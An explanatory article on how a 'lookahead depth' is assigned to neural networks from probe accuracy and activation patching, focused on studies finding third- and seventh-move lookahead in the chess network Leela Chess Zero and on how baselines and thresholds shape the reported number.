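# Assigning a lookahead depth to a neural network from probing and activation patching

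## What a lookahead depth measures and how the number is produced

The lookahead depth of a neural network is the number of future steps that researchers credit the network with considering when it chooses its current output. A step can be a move in a board game, an action in a puzzle, or a token, which is the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. In a conventional chess program, the depth is a setting in the code that controls how many moves ahead the program plays out. A trained network has no such setting, and nobody wrote its calculations by hand, so researchers have to infer from its internal numbers whether any of them relate to later moves, and how far ahead those moves are.

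Published lookahead depths vary widely. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported a depth of up to seven moves for the chess network Leela Chess Zero. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, predicted box movements in that puzzle game up to 50 steps in advance. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found that a language model writing out its reasoning holds usable information about roughly the next two tokens.

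To produce each of these numbers, the researchers measured a score at increasing distances, found that it mostly fell, and used a cut-off to turn the curve into a whole number. The Sokoban figure corresponds to an accuracy above 90%. The token figure marks where the right token was among the five best guesses more than half the time. The chess figure required little more than a score above that of a randomised network. Cruz describes the accuracy at the seventh move as "considerably low", and a 90% cut-off would have excluded that move.

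### Activations and probes

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer transforms the numbers from the previous layer and passes the result to the next. Researchers call the vector of numbers at one layer and one position an activation, or a hidden state. In a language model, the positions are the tokens of the text. In the chess network Leela, they are the 64 squares of the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of Leela with 15 layers and 768 numbers per square.

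A network's activations don't come labeled with what they represent, so researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict some fact from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes two separate trainings. The network learns its own task first, and its weights then stay fixed. The researcher runs it on a large set of inputs, saves the activations and pairs each one with the correct answer to the probing question, such as the square on which the third move of the best line lands. The probe is trained on most of these pairs, and its score is its accuracy on the rest.

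Repeating this at every distance gives a curve. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models continue 1,200 passages of ordinary text. For each layer and each distance *k*, they trained a separate probe on 1,000 of the passages to predict the token *k* places ahead, then tested it on the other 200. They counted a prediction as right if the true token was among the probe's five most likely, which gives a higher curve than counting only the top guess. The score also varies by layer (the third-move probe of Jenner and colleagues peaked after layer 12), so researchers have to choose which layer to report.

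Probe strength is how complex a function the probe can learn. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Jenner and colleagues used a bilinear probe, which combines the activations of two squares. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe is itself a small neural network.

A probe's strength matters for lookahead because a chess network's activations may still contain nearly the whole board position. A strong enough probe could compute the future moves from that position itself, without using anything the network has worked out. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue more generally that a flexible enough probe with enough training examples can learn any task the researcher sets, as long as the activations preserve everything in the input.

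### Baselines, control tasks and selectivity

Whether a probe score is high, such as the 87.8% in Belinkov's example, depends on the baseline, which is the score one can reach without the trained network's computation. One can get a baseline by guessing from how common each answer is (a frequency baseline), training the same probe directly on the board or the text (a raw-input baseline), or probing a network with the same architecture but random weights (an untrained-network baseline). The third-move probe of Jenner and colleagues scored 92% on the trained network and 15% on the random one.

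Different baselines remove different things from a probe's score. A random network still passes the input along in scrambled form, and a probe can decode a surprising amount from it, so subtracting the probe's score on that network removes part of what the probe could work out by itself. A frequency baseline removes only the lucky guesses. Because it is lenient, failing to beat it is decisive. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes at eight tokens ahead did no better than token frequencies at any layer. The baseline can also change with distance. Cruz found that probes on a randomised chess network scored notably higher for the first and second moves than for later ones, so using a single baseline for every distance would overstate the results for the nearest moves.

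Hewitt and Liang came at the problem from the other side and measured how much a probe can learn by rote. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a label drawn at random, the same label each time the word occurred. These labels reflect nothing about language, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which. They then defined

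selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. An MLP had almost the same accuracy on the real task, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. With a linear probe, the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

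A weak probe is safer for measuring lookahead because the question is what the network has already worked out, although such a probe will miss anything stored in a form too complex for it to decode. Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold, which seems right if the question is what the activations contain. Control tasks are also an imperfect fit for lookahead. Hewitt and Liang designed them for facts about single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them more broadly. The chess studies use randomised networks instead.

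### Activation patching and log odds

A probe can have high accuracy even if the network doesn't use the information the probe decodes. Activation patching tests whether the network uses it by changing an activation and checking how the output changes.

In chess the researcher starts from two nearly identical boards. On the clean board a certain move wins. The corrupted board differs in some detail, such as one missing pawn, and there the same move is no longer best. The researcher runs the network on the corrupted board and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean board but overwrites the activation at one square in one layer with the saved one. The remaining layers carry on as usual. If the network now gives the winning move a much lower probability, that square at that layer held something the choice depended on. If it happens to be the square where a piece will land on the third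 move, there is reason to think that the third move bears on the first. (The chess papers say "move" for what players call a ply, one move by one side, and they count the move about to be played as the first. The seventh move is thus six plies beyond the present choice.)

The corrupted board determines what the test can detect. Jenner and colleagues generated many small random changes to the board and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the output of a smaller, weaker network. They wanted differences that simple pattern recognition would miss.

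*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and copying it from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The results can differ because, when either of two components is sufficient on its own, corrupting only one leaves the behaviour unchanged.

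Jenner and colleagues used the first direction and measured the effect in log odds. The log odds of a move are the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives the move. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. If the correct move starts at a probability of 50%, this reduction lowers its odds from 1 to about 0.15 and its probability to 13%. A move that starts at 95% falls to 74%, so the network would still play it.

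Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logarithmic measures because the same internal change can shift a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also warn against all-or-nothing measures in exploratory work, since a component that contributes a good deal but falls short of the threshold will look irrelevant. A lookahead depth is an all-or-nothing measure of this kind, applied to each future step in turn.

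Patching needs a baseline as much as probing does, because disturbing almost any part of a network does some damage. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues used as their baseline the largest effect from any of the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. In layer 10 this baseline averaged 0.55, compared with 1.88 for the third move's landing square.

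### From a curve to a depth

Either kind of score can go into the same rule. Write *S*(*k*) for the score at distance *k* and *B*(*k*) for the baseline at that distance, and choose a threshold *t*. The depth is

the largest *k* for which *S*(*k*) − *B*(*k*) ≥ *t*.

A stricter version requires every nearer step to pass as well:

the largest *k* such that *S*(*j*) − *B*(*j*) ≥ *t* for every *j* from 1 to *k*.

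An invented example shows how much the lookahead depth depends on the threshold. Suppose a probe has the accuracies below, the baseline is 20% at every distance, and each accuracy has a standard error (the typical error from testing on a limited sample) of 1 percentage point.

| Distance *k* (invented data) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy *S*(*k*) | 90% | 70% | 48% | 35% | 24% | 21% |
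| Margin over baseline, in points | 70 | 50 | 28 | 15 | 4 | 1 |

The same network, probe and data give a depth of 2 if accuracy must reach 50% regardless of the baseline, 4 if it must beat the baseline by 10 points, and 5 if it must exceed the baseline by two standard errors. The last rule also depends on the size of the test set, because standard errors shrink as the test set grows. With six times as many test examples, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, the sixth step would also pass, and the depth would rise to 6 without any change in the network.

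The depths of 50 steps and two tokens both rest on an absolute level of accuracy. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, instead use a statistical threshold. They gave language models path-finding puzzles that require a known number of steps, and they credit a model with a given depth if its success rate beats random guessing at a significance level of one in 100,000, "even if the margin is small". To find the deepest strategy a model can learn, they apply the strict version of the rule, training the model at successive depths and stopping at the first one it fails.

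The strict and loose rules give the same depth when the curve falls steadily, but real curves have dips. Cruz's probe had more trouble with the fourth move, which is the opponent's, than with the fifth. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), which measures shared information between earlier and later activations instead of probe accuracy, reports more information about the second intermediate node of a path than about the first. The two rules differ drastically for patching in chess. Cruz found no significant direct effect for the squares of the opponent's replies, so if every ply counts, the strict rule gives Leela a depth of 1, while the loose rule gives 5 or 7. Counting only the player's own moves resolves the conflict, but readers can't tell that this choice was made if the reported result is just "seven". No rule can give a depth greater than the longest distance measured, and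 the longest puzzles in Cruz's analysis were seven moves.

### Decodable depth and causal depth

Probing and patching measure different things, so the depths they yield need separate names. Decodable depth is the greatest number of steps ahead at which a stated probe can read future steps from the network's activations, over a stated baseline and threshold. Causal depth is the greatest number of steps ahead at which intervening on the network's representation of a future step changes its current output by a stated amount.

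A network's activations can easily contain information that the network doesn't use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and left a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information. In one experiment that Belinkov describes, researchers trained models on data in which a certain property never varied, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict that property from the activations. Ma and Rui found something similar for future steps when they asked language models to complete rhyming couplets. In most of the larger models, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break, but patching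 that activation had almost no effect on the rhyme that followed.

Taufeeque and colleagues say that a network causally represents a plan only if a simple model can extract the future actions from the network's state and modifying that state changes the plan accordingly. This standard is sensible, but a future step can have a causal effect without determining which move the network plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines chess puzzles in which Leela's lookahead is active but the network still plays another move.

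### Lines, alternatives and layers

Decodable and causal depth both measure how far a represented line of play extends, but a network could represent a long line without comparing it with another. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word "search" for a process that generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. They looked for signs of search in the Sokoban network, such as an internal value for each plan, and found none, though they have low confidence in this negative result. Jenner and colleagues examined a single line of play per position and say they did not test for comparison between lines. Cruz later studied positions with two good continuations. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) measures depth and breadth separately, using the reasoning that language models write out during a board game. It defines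 depth as the maximum number of plies looked ahead and breadth as the number of candidate moves considered at the first ply. The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models. Because this figure comes from written text, it is neither a decodable nor a causal depth in the sense used here.

Depth in moves is also different from depth in layers. The Sokoban network has three layers, which it runs three times per step of the game while carrying a memory forward, and its 50-step figure is far larger than its number of layers, even counting the repeats. In Leela, Cruz traced information from the third, the fifth and, more faintly, the seventh move to the first through a single component in layer 12, so a more distant move does not need its own layer. Adding layers also does not reliably let a network look further ahead. Xu and colleagues trained a small eight-layer network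 from scratch on path-finding puzzles, and it learned to look three steps ahead. When they made it deeper, it still failed at four.

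## Leela Chess Zero and the third move

Jenner and colleagues studied a network that plays strong chess in a single pass from board to move, and their study set the pattern for later work on lookahead in chess networks. Such a network might rely on rules of thumb about the current position, or it might represent moves it will play later and use them to choose the present one.

### The network without its search

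Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine with two parts. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move, along with estimated chances of a win, a draw or a loss. A separate program, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. The researchers studied the network without the search, so any lookahead they found had to come from the network itself. The network is strong even without search. An account on the chess site Lichess that plays this way with a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings over 2600, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

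The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each layer has 24 attention heads, which can carry information from any square's vector to any other's.

Leela's developers trained this network to match the results of tree searches by an earlier Leela model. Its playing strength alone is weak evidence of lookahead, because a network could reproduce those results either by looking ahead itself or by learning which features of a position usually go with which results.

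In its last step, the network computes the score of each move from the final vectors of only the source square, where the piece starts, and the target square, where it lands. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network might also store information about future moves on those moves' source and target squares. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) later found that in a newer Leela network, the information that decides a move gathers on its source and target squares over the course of the layers. This result concerns the move about to be played, so it makes the guess about future moves more plausible but doesn't test it.

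The network originally took in the last eight board positions, so patching would have required a plausible false history for every altered board. The researchers therefore retrained it briefly to use only the current board, and it played as well as before.

### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Jenner and colleagues needed positions in which lookahead was likely to matter, so they started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles. In each puzzle, the player to move has only one winning move, and the principal variation (the best line of play for both sides) is provided. In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

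They filtered the puzzles using Little Demon 2, a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. If the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves, they dropped the puzzle, since simple heuristics might find that move. They also dropped it if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%. They required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the third move can't be predicted if the second is uncertain. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set.

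The researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solves because they had to know which line to look for. When Leela fails, it may be representing any one of many wrong lines, whereas the right line is unique.

These filters affect the size of the measured effects as well as the scope of the results. Jenner writes in a post about the project that early experiments on ordinary tactics puzzles were noisy and often showed small effects. Discarding the puzzles that a weak network could solve made the results "instantly cleaner". The researchers say they chose the exact thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on the results, but they adopted the filter itself after seeing weaker results without it.

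### Patching one square at a time

For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates for the corrupted board that patching requires. It made only one change to each, either adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving a piece other than a pawn to a different square. The program then chose one of the candidates.

1. Leela had to give the original winning move less than 10% probability on the altered board. Otherwise there would be no change in its choice to trace.
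2. The weak network's log odds for that move could fall by at most 0.2. A larger fall often meant that the change spoiled the move for an obvious reason, such as an enemy pawn attacking the target square.
3. The position could not become much better for the player. (Leela's win probability minus its loss probability could rise by at most 0.1.) This removed boards on which the old move lost its place only because an even better one had appeared, such as the capture of a queen.
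4. Of the boards that remained, the program took the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

This procedure targets whatever Leela computes that the weak network does not, which may be lookahead or a subtler kind of pattern recognition.

After choosing the altered board, the researchers patched every square at every layer, one at a time, and recorded how much the log odds of the winning move fell.

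The most important square changes with the layer. In the early layers it is the altered square (h6 in the example), because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers it is the target square of the first move, g6, because the network computes the move's score from that square. Both results follow from the network's design. In the middle layers, the target square of the third move, h4, is especially important, which the design does not require.

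Patching the third move's square at layer 10 has an effect of 1.88, compared with 0.55 for the strongest of the other 61 squares. This comparison is demanding because the researchers picked the strongest other square separately for each puzzle after seeing the effects, but took the third move's square from the principal variation beforehand. Sampling error is negligible, with two standard errors equal to 0.04 and 0.01, respectively.

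The effect varies a good deal around the average. In an interview with Filan (2024), *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that some puzzles show essentially no effect even after all the filtering. Where there is an effect, the winning move's probability often falls from 50% or 60% to around 10%. He and his colleagues looked at some of the exceptions by hand and could often explain them, but he granted that readers need not find this convincing.

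The researchers also repeated the measurement using Leela's estimated chance of winning instead of the move's probability, and found the same pattern. This adds only a little evidence, since the network computes both outputs from the same 15 layers.

### How the third move's square affects the first

If information about the third move's target square affects the choice of the first move, the attention heads are the obvious candidates for carrying it between squares. For every position, each head computes a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and each weight sets how much one square receives from another. Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time and found that head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

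Ablating that single weight, which means setting it to zero and leaving everything else alone, lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability of 50% down to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once had a much smaller effect. Leela computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so such a large effect from one of them is striking. The head's place in the network also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square is important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square matters most after layer 12.

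Still, a fall of that size occurred in only a minority of puzzles. In the others, Leela may depend less on the third move, or the information may travel by other routes. The researchers think other heads may well do similar work.

They also looked for heads that help work out what follows from the third move. By inspecting the weights, they identified 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads might carry information about what the rook would attack from there.

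To test this, they cut the flow of information out of the third move's target square, only in the heads that match the moving piece. They left the link to the piece's source square intact so the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles whose best line continues past the third move, so that the network had something left to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The same cut in the heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

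This effect is far more common than the effect of the single weight in L12H12, but harder to interpret. These heads probably have many simpler uses, as the researchers acknowledge. A rook head could also pass on the information that a rook on h4 would attack the king without the network representing any particular fourth or fifth move. The result is a reason to look for deeper lookahead, but it does not establish how deep the lookahead goes.

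### A probe modelled on an attention head

Patching indicates that the activations on the third move's target square are important, but not whether they identify the third move. The researchers based a test of this on the attention head L12H12. An attention head sets the weight between two squares largely by multiplying their vectors through a learned matrix, and in L12H12 the result was often largest for the pair of squares in question. The researchers could have used the head's own scores as predictions, but training had not optimised the head for that purpose, so they trained a new probe of the same form.

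Write *h*(*y*) for the vector at square *y* after a given layer, and *t*₁ and *t*₃ for the target squares of the first and third moves. The probe gives every square *y* a score,

*s*(*y*) = *h*(*y*)ᵀ *U*ᵀ *V* *h*(*t*₁) + *c*,

and turns the 64 scores into probabilities:

P(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = exp *s*(*y*) / Σ exp *s*(*z*), with the sum over all squares *z*.

The probe learns the matrices *U* and *V* and the bias *c*. Each matrix reduces a square's 768 numbers to 32, and the score measures how well the two short vectors match. The probe is called bilinear because, apart from the bias, the score is linear in each vector separately. A second probe of the same form takes the third move's target square and predicts its source square.

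The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was 92% on the trained network and 15% on the random one. The probe predicts only the third move's target square, although the paper describes it as predicting the third move. It is also given the first move's target square, which is reasonable because Leela's output supplies it.

Basing the probe's form on the ablation result tied the probe to a route that Leela has been shown to use for moving information. It also kept the probe too weak to work out a line of chess from the raw board, since the probe only compares the vectors of two squares.

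The random network is a weaker control than the gap between 15% and 92% suggests. In a trained network, the vector at h4 may contain useful facts about the current position that a random network has not learned to compute, such as which pieces can reach the square and whether they would give check from there. The baseline therefore makes it unlikely that the probe does all the computation itself, but the probe could still be picking out h4 from these facts.

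Jenner told Filan that the probing result alone would be "very suggestive" but hard to interpret. In his view, the interventions are causal, but connecting them with lookahead takes some interpretation. An obvious way to combine the two would be to edit the move the probe decodes and see whether Leela changes its move to match. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harmed Leela's play, but so did random changes. The researchers have decoded the third move and shown that its square matters, but they have no result in which adding a direction from the probe makes Leela choose a particular different move.

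*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows why this gap matters. The study used a probe to find a direction that represents pins (a pinned piece cannot move without exposing its king to attack) in the activations of another chess transformer that plays without search. Patching along that direction changed the network's evaluation of positions. However, a control direction for a broader concept, nearly at right angles to the first, had a larger effect, and the recommended move rarely changed. Jenner and colleagues compared the third move's square with other squares, but patching a square replaces everything stored there, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the future move from that of other information about the same square.

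### What "third move" counts

The count starts with the present move, so the third move (the rook's move to h4 in the example) comes two plies after the move Leela is choosing and is Leela's next move. A chess player would call the puzzle a mate in two. The same finding could be described as a lookahead depth of three if the count includes the present move, two if it includes only later plies, or one if it includes only Leela's own later moves.

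Patching the target square of the second move, the opponent's reply, has no unusual effect, so the causal evidence does not extend to that move. Jenner and colleagues say they are unsure why, but offer two possible explanations. The reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, partly because the filters require it to be, so the network may have little to work out. Alternatively, the measure may be unable to detect the reply. It registers an effect only when patching lowers the network's rating of the first move, and losing track of the opponent's best reply should not lower that rating.

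In 83% of the puzzles, the first and second moves land on the same square, as they do when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, so patching that square disturbs both moves. The researchers checked the other 17% separately, and the second move's square did not stand out there either. Cruz later found that probes can predict the opponent's moves with high accuracy, so the second move can be decoded, but it has not been shown to play a causal role.

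Three is also a lower bound, because it is the greatest depth the experiment could have detected. The study did not test for representations of any particular later move, and most of its puzzles end at the third ply, with only two moves by the player.

### Lookahead or learned patterns

The main objection to the study came from p.b., a user of the discussion site LessWrong, who argued that a network could produce all of this evidence by recognising patterns that span several moves. For instance, a network might learn from many examples that the knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the black king is on h8, a white piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Over time it would also learn the exceptions, such as when a black knight on g2 guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check.

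A pattern-matching network would also need information about h4, since the pattern fails if the rook cannot safely go there. Patching h4 would therefore damage its choice of move, as it does in Leela. p.b. thinks such a network differs from one that looks ahead in how it gets the information. If neither had seen the bishop's block in this kind of position, the network that looks ahead would still find it by going through the moves, while the pattern-matching network would miss it. On this argument, probing and patching cannot distinguish the two even in principle.

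Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between memorising a position and learning a general algorithm. A network might learn the pattern for these exact squares, or for their mirror image as well. It might learn more generally that a pawn which cannot leave its file does not really protect g6. More small steps like these lead to a general algorithm, and he guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle. He thinks some of the evidence, mainly from the attention heads, points to mechanisms that Leela uses across a broad range of positions.

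To test for lookahead, the user p.b. proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but removing one tactical theme from the checkmate training only. A network that looks ahead should still predict checkmates that use this theme, because it has learned the moves from the other task and can evaluate where they lead. Jenner doubted that the result would be clear. He expected a network to generalise correctly to a very narrow theme whether or not it looks ahead, and he thought the outcome for a broader theme would depend on how much computation the two tasks share.

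In September 2024, p.b. published a different test in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. It used 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move, and Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of them. If Leela had calculated the forced mate, its estimated chance of winning should have been close to 100%. The estimate averaged about 40% on mates where Leela found the first move and about 30% on the others. Leela also did better on longer mates than on shorter ones, the reverse of what one would expect from step-by-step calculation. The post concludes that such calculation might contribute occasionally but cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's strength.

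Jenner answered that these problems are probably so hard that Leela often finds the first move by luck, because it looks natural. He and his colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by dropping puzzles that the weak network could solve. He also thought it quite plausible that lookahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

The objection seems right about the methods. Patching and probing can show what information a network uses, but they reveal little about how the network arrived at it. The most extreme version of the objection holds that Leela stores a separate pattern for each kind of position. The evidence from L12H12 counts against that version, since the same connection matters in many different puzzles. A depth of three is best read as how far along the line of play the relevant information lies, and it does not establish that Leela plays out the line.

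### Solved tactical puzzles as a sample

The results hold for positions in which a short forced line wins, a weak network misses it and Leela finds it. In the first version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues called the findings "an existence proof" of learned lookahead, which fairly describes what such a sample can support. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and Jenner reports that, anecdotally, the mechanisms are much less common in random positions. He also points out that much of Leela's strength comes from making good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game.

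It is unclear whether the network looks ahead in positions where the tests find no lookahead. Jenner told Filan he suspects that it always does some, because a network probably can't easily switch a mechanism off completely, but that this often makes no difference because simpler heuristics already give the right move. Patching could not confirm this, since it only detects information that affects the output.

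Keeping only solved puzzles means that in every remaining puzzle, the best third move is also the one Leela would play when it got there. The 92% therefore doesn't measure how well a probe would do where the line Leela would play differs from the best line. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the tests on puzzles that Leela's final output gets wrong.

Within the sample, the results depend on the type of puzzle. Filtering leaves sacrifices overrepresented. The first and second moves share a target square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The effects are generally much stronger in these puzzles than in the rest. For L12H12, the pattern reverses when the first two moves land on different squares. Zeroing the weight between the third and first moves' squares then does less damage than zeroing all the others, so the head may have a different function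 in those puzzles. Cruz likewise found that L12H12 matters most in three-move puzzles where the opponent captures on the square of the first move and the third move goes elsewhere. A single average over all 22,500 puzzles, such as the 1.88, therefore combines positions that Leela seems to handle differently.

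## Leela Chess Zero and the seventh move

Cruz reused the methods of Jenner and colleagues on the same retrained copy of Leela, but looked for later moves in longer puzzles. The reported lookahead depth rose from three moves to seven.

The seventh move comes six plies after the one Leela is choosing and is the player's third move after it. If it gives checkmate, a chess player would call the puzzle a mate in four. Counted in the player's own later moves, the depth rose from one to three.

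### Longer puzzles and looser filters

For the third and fifth moves, Cruz reused the roughly 22,000 puzzles of Jenner and colleagues. Few of those reach seven moves, so Cruz built a new set of 2,200 from the full Lichess database of 4 million puzzles. In each, the principal variation is exactly seven moves long, and the seventh move lands on a square that none of the player's earlier moves uses, so that patching that square doesn't disturb two of the player's moves at once.

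Seven-move puzzles are scarce, so Cruz relaxed the filters. The weak network could now give the first move a probability of up to 20%, compared with an earlier limit of 5% according to Cruz, or 10% according to Jenner and colleagues. The opponent's first reply no longer had to be obvious. Leela still had to give a probability of at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but Cruz lists no such condition for the fifth or seventh.

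These changes probably make the seventh move harder to detect. Simple heuristics may solve some of the new puzzles, and Jenner told Filan he suspects that lookahead has less influence on Leela's output where heuristics already give the right move. In other puzzles, Leela might leave the official line at the fifth or seventh move, and the probe's target would then be a move that Leela would never play.

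### Grouping puzzles by target square

Jenner and colleagues had found that their results depended on whether the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed. In longer lines, moves can share squares in many more ways, so Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares its moves land on. The first move's square is numbered 1. Each new square gets the next number, and a move to a square already used repeats that square's number.

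The knight sacrifice on g6 belongs to set 112 because the pawn captures on g6 and the rook then goes to h4. In set 11223, the player makes two such sacrifices, the opponent captures them on squares 1 and 2, and the player makes the fifth move of the line to square 3. Set 11233 starts like 112, then the opponent makes the fourth move to a new square and the player captures the piece there.

Three moves can share squares in 5 ways, five moves in 52 and seven in 877, although many of these patterns are impossible or rare in chess. Cruz checked several subsets of 112, found that the starting squares made no significant difference to the patching results, and left them out of the labels.

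### Probing for the later moves

Cruz probed every layer on the set 1123456, in which the opponent captures the first piece moved and every later move lands on a new square. Accuracy was lower for moves further ahead. It rose through the layers, then dropped sharply at the last one. Cruz attributes this drop to the network's outputs depending mainly on the move about to be played.

The probe's accuracy on the seventh move was low, but higher than that of the same probe on a randomised network. Cruz calls it "non-negligible" in the main text and "only slightly better" than the random network's in an appendix. Cruz names no threshold and plots the accuracies without tabulating them, so readers who want to apply their own cut-off have to estimate the values from the plot.

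Because the margin is so small, the choice of baseline matters more than it did for the third move. The whole advantage might come from the trained network's better description of the current position. Training the probe on the board itself, together with the true first move, would be a useful further check.

A shortage of data may well lower the curve too. The seven-move collection has about 2,200 puzzles, and 1123456 is only one of its sets, whereas Jenner and colleagues trained their third-move probe on nearly 16,000. The shortage cannot account for the whole decline, because it also affects the nearer moves in the same set.

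### Patching the fifth and seventh moves

Patching the fifth move's square lowered the log odds of the correct first move in most five-move sets. The effect was strong in 11223, moderate in 11234 and almost absent in 11233. Cruz noticed that the third move follows the same order, depending on how the last three moves relate to one another:

| Last three moves of the line | Third move | Fifth move | Seventh move |
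|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent captures the player's piece, player moves elsewhere | 112: strongest | 11223: strongest | 1123445: about the same as 1123456 |
| All three land on different squares | 123: intermediate | 11234: intermediate | 1123456: small |
| Player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | 122: weakest | 11233: weakest | 1123455: weakest |

Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela handles the third, fifth and seventh moves with similar mechanisms. The attention head L12H12 provides some evidence for this. It carries information from the third move's square to the first's, and in 11223 it also carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. There are exceptions. In 12334, for example, the head mainly connects the third move to the first, although Cruz's pattern predicts a link from the fifth.

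The effects in the bottom row may be weak partly because of a limitation of patching. In that row, the opponent's move and the player's capture involve the same square, so patching it disturbs both. Losing the capture should make the first move look worse, while losing the opponent's defence might make it look better, so the two effects could partly cancel.

For the seventh move, patching had a small effect in most sets, and the size of the effect varied considerably. L12H12 had a small role in carrying information from the seventh move to the first in three sets, including 1123456. In 1234567, where all seven squares differ, the important links were between squares that Cruz could not identify.

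Cruz concludes that the seventh move is probably near the limit of Leela's lookahead. The study did not test longer puzzles, so this conclusion rests on the shrinking effect and the low probe accuracy. For a rough comparison, Lin and colleagues tested BT4, a newer and larger Leela network, without search on Lichess checkmate puzzles. It solved 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% of mates in three, 77.6% of mates in four and 70.7% of mates in five. A mate in five takes nine plies, and accuracy does not collapse after seven. But a network can find the first move of a long mate without representing the last one, so these scores do not show that BT4 looks nine plies ahead.

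### The opponent's moves and the gap in the curve

When Cruz patched the square of the second or fourth move, it had no significant direct effect in any set where it was distinct from the player's squares. Probes still decoded both sides' moves with high accuracy in the set 12345, where every move has its own square. Accuracy generally peaked at layer 13, and the fourth move was harder to decode than the fifth.

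Cruz suggests that Leela uses information about the opponent's moves indirectly, perhaps spread over several components, so that patching one square misses it. Jenner and colleagues offered two explanations for the second move. The first, that the reply is obvious, works less well for the fourth move because the filters never required that move to be obvious. The second is that losing information about the opponent's best reply should not make Leela rate the first move lower, and this applies equally to both moves.

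A less forced fourth move would also be harder to predict. The fifth can still be easier if the same follow-up works against several replies. For example, if the king has two escape squares and the same queen move gives mate in either case, the player can plan the fifth move without knowing the fourth.

If every ply up to the assigned depth must pass a threshold, the decodable depth of 12345 is 5 when the threshold is low and 3 when it lies between the accuracies for the fourth and fifth moves. The causal depth under the same rule is 1, because the second move fails. The causal depth is 5 if only the player's own moves count and the third and fifth both pass, or if the depth is defined by the farthest detectable move.

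The causal figure of seven comes from applying either of these more lenient rules to the longer puzzles. Skipping the opponent's moves is reasonable if patching cannot detect them, but the figure then means less, because whether a plan works in chess depends on the opponent's replies. Cruz has evidence that information about those replies can be decoded, but no evidence that it has a direct effect.

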